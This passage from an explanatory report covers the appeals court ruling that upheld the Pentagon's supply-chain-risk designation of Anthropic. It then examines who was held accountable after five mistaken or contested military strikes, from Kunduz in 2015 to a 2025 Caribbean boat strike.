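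The appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25, under a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who manipulates a product in a way that denies its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no way to switch off a running model, but this did not help its case, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department will need new versions.

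On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's views. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that "The nub of this dispute was contractual." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority did not disagree with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

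On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

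Neither court ruled on how much human judgment a strike requires, but the appeals court's reading could still affect what suppliers can enforce. If "manipulating" a product includes openly building limits into it, OpenAI's classifiers might fit the definition each time they block a military request. The Pentagon has agreed to those classifiers, so it has no reason to object for now. But if the two sides disagreed over a revised Directive, OpenAI would risk the same designation by enforcing its red line. Bot Mutiny quotes Henderson's warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

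## Who has been held to account after mistaken strikes

Governments and companies that promise "human responsibility" for the use of force imply that a human will be held to account if a strike goes wrong. Five strikes since 2015 can test that promise, because humans plainly made the decisions.

No public account reports that AI played a part in any of the five attacks. US Central Command's explanation of the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 does not mention it (CENTCOM, 2016). Neither do the public accounts of the Dutch strike on Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, or the American attack on a boat in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025. In the fifth case, the Israeli attack on the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza in April 2024, the army's lead investigator said officers had identified supposed Hamas gunmen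 from drone video alone, according to the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (DFAT, 2024). Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote the report for the Australian government.

In the boat attack, an admiral deliberately ordered a second strike on two survivors, so it was not a case of mistaken identity. It still tests the promise, because officials and reporters have variously named the admiral and the defense secretary as the person who decided.

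Five famous cases cannot show how often anyone is held to account for a mistaken strike. They probably make accountability look more common than it is, because most strikes never get a published inquiry. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of Central Command told senators he had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran.

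### The decisions and the outcomes

| Strike | Who decided | How far away | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz | The ground force commander and a gunship crew | The crew overhead, the commander on the ground | Both thought the target was an insurgent-held site about 400 meters from the hospital |
| Hawija | Dutch officials, within a US-led coalition | They approved the strike before the flight | American advice that civilian deaths were unlikely at night |
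| Kabul | A strike team, with 22 people directly involved | They followed the target by video | They believed they had found an imminent threat |
| World Central Kitchen | A major and a reserve colonel on a brigade's staff | They followed the convoy by drone | They thought the vehicles were carrying Hamas gunmen and had not received the convoy's plan |
| Boat, second strike | Admiral Frank Bradley | In North Carolina, with about 45 minutes to decide | Two survivors were clinging to the wreck |

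The outcomes below are those on the public record. It shows no criminal prosecution after any of the five.

| Strike | Crew or operators | Commanders and staff officers | Minister | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz | Reprimands, retraining and reviews of three flight certifications | Reprimands, and some lost their commands | No penalty | Condolence payments and $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital |
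| Hawija | No penalty | No penalty | A later minister apologized | Denied liability but funded a €4 million scheme |
| Kabul | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Changed its procedures |
| World Central Kitchen | No penalty reported for the drone operators | Two dismissed from their posts, three reprimanded | No penalty | The army chief apologized |
| Boat, second strike | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | The Pentagon's watchdog is reviewing the targeting process |

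After Kunduz and the World Central Kitchen strikes, the people nearest the decision and some of their superiors were held to account. No one was held to account after the Kabul strike. The Dutch state answered for the Hawija strike about ten years later. In the boat case, the White House said that the admiral had made the decision and that it was correct.

### Lighter penalties at higher ranks

The Kunduz attack killed 42 people at a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The gunship's targeting system had malfunctioned and directed the crew to an open field, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. One crew member identified the correct building, but the gunship fired on the hospital. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because none of them knew the building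 was a hospital.

Investigators of the Kunduz strike identified 16 service members for possible discipline. The 16 included a two-star general and the special forces commander on the ground, according to KPBS (2016). CENTCOM listed equipment failures, fatigue and a high pace of operations among the causes, but it announced no penalty for anyone who had supplied the equipment or set the pace. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) is therefore only partly right to cite Kunduz as a military example of the moral crumple zone, with nobody at higher levels taking responsibility for the systems that led to the tragedy.

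The World Central Kitchen case shows more clearly how penalties varied with rank. The charity had given the army its vehicles, staff photos and route in advance, but the detailed plan never reached the brigade. That night a guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air, and brigade officers decided that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. Their superiors refused a first request to strike because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander then prohibited further strikes around aid convoys that night. When the charity's three cars drove away from the warehouse, brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and struck them all within about four minutes, killing seven people.

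According to DFAT, any strike in that zone needed the division commander's approval. Officers also broke the army's procedures by firing on the second and third cars without identifying them again. Binskin attributed six of the seven deaths to that violation.

Within four days the chief of the general staff had dismissed the brigade's chief of staff and the major who guided the strikes from their posts. He reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the general in charge of Southern Command. The lighter penalties for the senior officers are defensible, because the two dismissed officers had acted against a superior's direction. But the failure to pass on the plan happened above the brigade, and if the reprimands were for that failure, they were a small penalty. The army did not publish a separate reason for each officer's punishment.

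In August 2026 the army announced it would not open a criminal investigation. According to the IDF, the chief military prosecutor made the decision in place of the Military Advocate General because the Advocate General knew one of the people involved professionally. The army's statement also said the convoy had left its agreed route (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). But the lead investigator had told Binskin that nobody discovered the change of route until later and that it played no part in the strikes. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the army's account and said the army had known the charity's team was unarmed.

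### Kabul and the "process breakdown"

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and intelligence suggested another attack was coming. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the review of the strike, found that the people involved "truly believed" they were targeting an imminent threat, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). CBS News reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

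Said found no crime and no negligence. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. As in the hypothetical warehouse case, that left no main culprit to punish. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that the strike team had not taken every feasible step to protect civilians, and that the Pentagon's short public summary did not justify clearing everyone.

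Said left decisions about discipline to the chain of command. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin passed the report to the generals who led Central Command and Special Operations Command. They recommended changes to how US forces conduct strikes but no discipline, and Austin approved the changes (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*).

### A partner's intelligence

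The Dutch officials who approved the Hawija strike were in much the same position as an officer who relies on targeting software, because they received a confident recommendation and could not test it. The target was a factory where Islamic State made car bombs. American investigators had advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, but the bombing set off a huge secondary explosion that killed at least 85 civilians, according to PAX, a Dutch peace organization. Just Security reports that a Dutch commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, found that the Dutch military had no intelligence of its own on the site and could not verify what the Americans told it.

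Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the defence minister at the time, told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. The commission found this was untrue and the pilot had no say, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). Her statement made the pilot look like a safeguard, so parliament had less reason to ask about the people who had approved the strike.

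*Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (Shafaq News, 2026) quotes a later minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who apologized in Iraq in January 2026 for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". The phrase is accurate but incomplete, because although the Americans supplied the intelligence, Dutch officials chose to bomb based on information they could not check, and they can answer for that choice. A commander who blamed a wrong recommendation on the software could likewise answer for choosing to act on it.

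### An admiral and a defense secretary

On September 2, 2025, US forces struck a boat that the government said was carrying drugs. Two of the 11 people aboard survived and climbed onto the overturned hull. Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, consulted his chief lawyer at Fort Bragg and ordered a second strike about 45 minutes after the first. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) quotes the Pentagon's legal manual, which calls attacks on people left helpless by shipwreck "dishonorable and inhumane". An unnamed lawmaker told Turse that Bradley had said the lawyer considered the second strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected.

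Bradley had nearly everything that supporters of close human judgment ask for, including time, a lawyer and the authority to stop. An aircraft was filming the survivors as they waved. Few of the officers in the other four cases had as many of these advantages. His closeness to the decision made it easy to identify who gave the order, but the two men were still killed, and he has faced no known penalty. By December 2025 he was leading the larger Special Operations Command.

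Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he watched the first strike live, left for a meeting and heard about the second a couple of hours later. According to Military Times (2025), the White House and Hegseth repeatedly placed responsibility for the second strike on Bradley, while Hegseth called him a hero and his decision correct.

Accounts of Hegseth's original order conflict. The Washington Post reported he had given a spoken directive to "kill everybody", according to News From The States (2025). After a briefing, lawmakers said Bradley had denied receiving such an order. Yet one of them, Representative Adam Smith, summarized the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat", in WPLG Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn’t issue ‘kill’ order before secondary attack* (2025). If Smith is right, Hegseth had already decided who should die, Bradley was deciding whether that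 still applied to two shipwrecked men, and each could answer for his own decision.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's watchdog opened a review of whether forces in U.S. Southern Command's region had followed the six-phase targeting cycle. The review's stated aim, in the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), does not include deciding whether anyone should face discipline. Strikes on boats continued, and one on November 30 killed six people, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026). Unnamed officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon's unreleased casualty report for 2025 counted no civilians among those killed on the boats, which would leave no official civilian deaths for anyone to explain.

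### Accepting responsibility without a penalty

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, told reporters in September 2021 that he was fully responsible for the Kabul strike. He was also one of the two generals Austin asked for recommendations, so he helped decide whether anyone would face consequences for it.

Israel's army chief also took responsibility for the World Central Kitchen deaths and apologized, then penalized people up to one level below him. Binskin reported that the victims' families did not consider this a proper apology from a high enough level. Brekelmans apologized for a strike in Hawija and for years of wrong information to parliament, which largely predated his time as minister. His apology had value, and PAX found that people in Hawija welcomed it, but it had no consequences for the officials who made the original decisions.

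After Kunduz, the United States paid about 170 people between $3,000 and $6,000 each, or about $500,000 to $1 million in total. It set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF called the punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction and doubted they would deter anyone.

### Whom the public blames

Voters could punish leaders for mistaken strikes when courts and commanders do not. In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon failed, although they also blamed its designers and programmers.

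Experiments on civilian software suggest that some of the blame could fall on the machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes two surveys, each of 200 people, about bail decisions that either an AI system or a human made or advised on. Participants thought the AI had less of a duty than a human to carry out and oversee the task, but they assigned the two about equal blame and liability for the result. In three further studies, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people's willingness to blame an AI system depended most on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. That finding rests on participants' written explanations, because an attempt to change how autonomous the system seemed had failed.

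A bail hearing is a poor model for a bombing in a foreign country, where the public may never learn what the software recommended. People who blame a program also don't necessarily blame the humans involved any less. But an official who could be dismissed over a mistake would have good reason to emphasize the software's part in it.

### Punishment, candor and learning

There is a serious case for punishing fewer people. The Kunduz and Kabul investigators found that the people involved honestly misunderstood what they were attacking. An officer who expects a court-martial may also stay silent about the confusing screen or missing document that caused the mistake, which leaves the next officer with the same problem.

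Israel's system partly deals with this by separating fact-finding from prosecution. Soldiers must cooperate with the fact-finding team, but military police cannot use its report as evidence and must collect their own. In the World Central Kitchen case, the team reported within 72 hours, and Binskin judged that it had identified most of the major failures. The decision on a criminal investigation came more than two years later. By then the army had reviewed 150 incidents in Gaza and announced decisions on five. It opened criminal investigations into two of the five, which were its first of the war into troops' conduct in Gaza.

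Kunduz is evidence that an armed force can punish people for a mistaken strike and still learn from it. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, and commanders then disciplined people. The US command in Afghanistan retrained more than 9,000 personnel, verified the coordinates of medical sites, and began loading the list of protected places into aircraft before takeoff. Because the penalties were administrative, the case does not show what would have happened if witnesses had feared prison.

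The Hawija case also gives reason to doubt that leniency makes officials candid. The officials involved faced no known penalty, yet parliament received incorrect information for years. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says it later had a separate commission trace what had happened to the video of a flight over the site, partly to establish what the local commander knew when he wrote his report.

Lessons can also be lost if nobody is held accountable for dropping them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, drawing on nine earlier studies. The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. Officials then proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department ended funding for a shared data system, stopped holding oversight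 meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department followed federal law on civilian casualties, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that it needed one.

Disciplining people for abandoning a known safeguard would do little to deter operators from speaking up about honest mistakes. It would mostly affect senior people, who have time to think, receive the warnings and control the budget.
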